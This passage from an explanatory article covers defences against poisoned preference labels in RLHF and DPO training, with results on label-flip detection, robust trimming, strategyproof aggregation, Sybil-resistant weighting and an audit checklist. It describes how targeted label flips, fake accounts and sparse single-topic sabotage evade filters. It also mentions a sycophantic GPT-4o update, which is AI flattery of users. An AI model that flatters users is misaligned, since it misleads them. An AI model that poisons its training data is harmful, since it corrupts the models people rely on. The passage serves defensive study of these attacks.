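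The method also found errors in the unaltered dataset. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. They judged 38 of the suspect labels to be right and the rest to be ties, so a developer should use the ranking to choose labels for review, not to delete them automatically.

As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to suit the problem. The test for labels that favoured length used comparisons in which the better answer was short. With trusted comparisons from a different dataset, the 80 per cent figure fell to 62. An attack on a topic that the trusted set doesn't cover could therefore escape detection. *SAFER* (2025) instead uses interpretable features inside the reward model to pick out suspect labels.

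### Judging users as well as labels

A user's labels together give much stronger evidence of manipulation than any single label. Suppose honest users disagree with a model's prediction on 25 per cent of comparisons, and saboteurs who reverse every choice disagree on 75 per cent. An honest user would disagree on at least 8 of 10 comparisons about once in 2,400 cases, while a saboteur would do so about half the time.

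Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tested this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a classifier that learned to recognise unsafe chat messages. It trained on about 200 messages, each labelled safe or unsafe by a simulated user. Half the users were trolls, most of whom reversed 80 per cent of their labels. The filters trained a model on part of the data, predicted the labels of the rest, and removed labels or whole users that disagreed too much with the predictions. The table gives the final classifier's error rates.

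| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who mark only unsafe messages, as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two filters worked best against ordinary trolls, although nearly half of the labels it removed were correct. Without trolls, every filter in the table slightly increased the error rate. All of them also increased it in the last column, where the trolls submitted subtly unsafe messages and labelled them safe. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model used for filtering could not learn to recognise them.

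In a second test, on 527 real messages to Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, considering the user's other messages again improved troll detection. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated retraining, but they note that filtering errors might compound over rounds or correct themselves.

### Training that tolerates flipped labels

Instead of trying to identify flipped labels, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the damage that any flips could do. They build on their earlier finding that, in log-linear DPO, each flip shifts the pull on the model's weights by a fixed amount. The size of that shift is

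impact score = β × length of the difference between the two answers' features.

The score is the same whichever answer is labeled the winner, so the developer can calculate it before training and an attacker can't change it by flipping the label. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but reduces their weight, most of all for the highest scores.

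The guarantee for Trim-K compares training on the attacked data with ordinary DPO on clean labels. With N pairs in total and at most K flips, the average pull on the weights differs by no more than

bias from removing pairs + K × δ / (N − K),

where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. If training also stays within a bounded region where the loss curves enough, the final model stays within a fixed distance of the clean one, however long training runs.

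This guarantee doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. The developer can't measure the bias without clean labels, and has to use an upper limit calculated from the scores. The total is then always larger than the limit for ordinary DPO with no defence, where K flips can shift the average pull by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. Yang and colleagues also say that the guarantee doesn't rank the methods.

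The evidence that trimming helps is experimental. In the main experiment, researchers flipped 30 per cent of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table gives the KL divergence between the model trained on clean labels and each attacked model, so lower is better. "Penalty" means an added penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips towards a target model |
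|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than ordinary DPO because the 30 per cent of pairs it removed, those with the highest scores, included only 42 per cent of the flips and many honest labels. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement in that column, and trimming reduced the divergence by a further 9 per cent. WDPO, an existing method, did slightly better, at 0.103.

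The 42 per cent figure means that an audit of the highest-scoring pairs would find flips only 1.4 times as often as an audit of random pairs. A score that measures only the size of a label's effect is thus a weaker guide than one that also measures the effect's direction, as influence functions do.

Noise-corrected DPO assumes that preference labels are flipped at random, which is dangerous when the flips are targeted. It adjusts the loss so that random flips cancel out on average, which increases each label's influence on training. At an assumed flip rate of 30 per cent, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.75 has four times the influence it has in ordinary DPO. Targeted flips don't cancel out, so their influence grows too.

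All these defences push the model further from the clean model when the attack is small or absent. With clean labels and K wrongly set at 30 per cent, the KL divergence from the clean model was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. In smaller tests on three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20 or 30 per cent of labels were flipped, but at 5 per cent they ended up roughly twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO, or further. KL divergence doesn't measure answer quality, and a small overall divergence could still hide a change on one topic.

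The guarantee covers only log-linear models. In a preliminary test on a very small neural network, with 30 per cent of labels flipped, adding Trim-K to the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.141 to 0.115.

### Making it pointless to lie

Annotators who care about the outcome can gain by exaggerating their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators who value different features, say accuracy and friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, and answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But if the first annotator claims to dislike friendliness, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

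A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either let one fixed annotator decide every outcome or always choose between the same two options.

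An approximately strategyproof alternative estimates each annotator's reward function separately, takes the median weight for every feature, and chooses a model that does well even under pessimistic estimates. If five annotators give a feature weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −100, the average is −19.2 but the median is 1. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator provides more labels.

The method requires rewards that are linear in known features, models that can combine those features freely, and labels from each annotator that cover every policy the training could produce. It also treats each annotator account as a separate person, so an attacker with more than half of the accounts would control the median. On a feature that divides users 60 to 40, the median always lies within the majority's range, so the method protects minorities poorly.

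### Limits on retraining and tests before release

Including reference data in retraining limits how far manipulated picks can move a model, but it also weakens the effect of honest picks. Capping each account's share of the training set restricts heavy users as well as attackers. If a round uses 100,000 picks and allows 10 per account, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to supply 10 per cent of the picks.

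Before releasing a new version, the developer should compare it with the old one using judges whose feedback was not used in training. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not use such judges.

Overall comparisons can miss narrow changes, but counting words can reveal some of them. If an attack raises mentions of a brand from 1 to 3 per cent of answers, about 770 answers from each version of the model are enough to detect it. A developer who doesn't know what to look for can check 10,000 words and names at once, but avoiding hundreds of false alarms requires a stricter threshold and about 2,900 answers from each version. Either check works only if the prompts cover the affected subject, and neither will detect a false claim made in ordinary words.

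### When filters remove minorities and miss attackers

Filters that flag unusual choices can remove honest minorities and miss careful attackers. Suppose a service with 10,000 users applies the earlier rule of removing anyone who disagrees with the model on at least 8 of 10 comparisons. Of these users, 200 are saboteurs who reverse every choice, and 1,000 are honest people whose tastes lead them to disagree 60 per cent of the time. The rule removes about 105 saboteurs, 167 members of the honest minority and 4 other users.

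Collecting more labels per user makes the filter remove more of the minority. With 100 labels per user and a threshold of 45 disagreements, it removes nearly everyone in the minority and almost nobody in the majority. The next model then learns even less about the minority's tastes, so minority users disagree with it even more.

A saboteur who reverses only 5 of 100 choices, all on one topic, would disagree with the majority choice about 27.5 times on average. Honest users in the majority average 25 disagreements, and their individual counts often differ from that average by four or more. A filter that removes users who disagree too often would therefore keep this saboteur but remove honest users with minority preferences.

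*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found a similar weakness in a statistical test for unusual voters. The test flags users whose voting records are less likely than 99 per cent of simulated honest records. When their target wasn't involved, attackers who voted at random were caught, but those who followed the public ranking were not. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed attackers who copied it, but gave everyone less accurate information. Filters on unusual votes reduced but did not eliminate manipulation in Min and colleagues' simulations of vote rigging.

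Unusual labels can have other honest causes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that disagreement between annotators is often structured, not just noise, and considers how the same person's labels may change with their state while working. A sudden change in someone's choices therefore doesn't prove an attack either.

One way to limit manipulation is to judge accounts by evidence other than the preferences they report. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the scoring system of Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos. The system treats users as trusted if their email addresses come from organisations where nobody can easily create many accounts, and trusted users can vouch for others. Trusted members of a minority therefore keep their full weight in the scores, however unusual their tastes are.

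Tournesol also limits the influence of unverified users without excluding them. For each video, their combined extra weight can't exceed 2 units plus 10 per cent of the trusted users' total. If 100 fully trusted people have publicly rated a video, all the accounts with no trust share 12 units, whether there are 12 of them or 1,200, so fake accounts can make up at most 11 per cent of the total weight.

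This limit protects the result better than it protects honest people who can't get verified. If 12 such people rate the video and an attacker adds 1,188 fake accounts, each honest person's weight falls from 1 unit to 0.01. The limit is also looser when few trusted people take part. With three fully trusted raters, unverified accounts can hold 43 per cent of the weight.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) formalizes such limits. A voting rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if changing people's voting weights by a total of w changes no score by more than L × w. With L at 0.01, ten accounts of weight 1 can shift a score by at most 0.1. In a curation loop, even an error of 0.1 in the reward could matter, because it can build up over many rounds.

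A developer can also give groups of users explicit weights, as when a loop alternates between two rewards in fixed proportions. This protects a minority's share from an influx of other users, but attackers can join the minority. Suppose a group of 500 people has 5 per cent of the weight on a service with 10,000 users. If 500 fake accounts join the group, they gain half of its weight, though only 2.5 per cent of the total. The developer also has to know who belongs to each group, which may require sensitive information. And the developer has to decide how much weight each group deserves, which no statistical test can settle.

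### A checklist for running or auditing a loop

1. Record which account gave each pick or label, when, and which model produced the outputs.
2. Cap each account's contribution to a round, and set the curated share explicitly.
3. Measure how often a trusted panel agrees with labels known to be honest, and update this baseline when the product changes.
4. In each round, re-judge a random sample to look for broad attacks and the most influential labels to look for targeted ones.
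5. Before removing users for unusual choices, look for independent evidence about their accounts and check which groups would lose their say.
6. Test any robust training method on clean data too, and compare its cost with the damage from the attacks you expect.
7. Compare each new version with the last one using independent judges, and search its answers for words and claims that have become more common.
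8. Keep earlier models and the original labels, so that you can undo a bad round and retrain without the suspect data.
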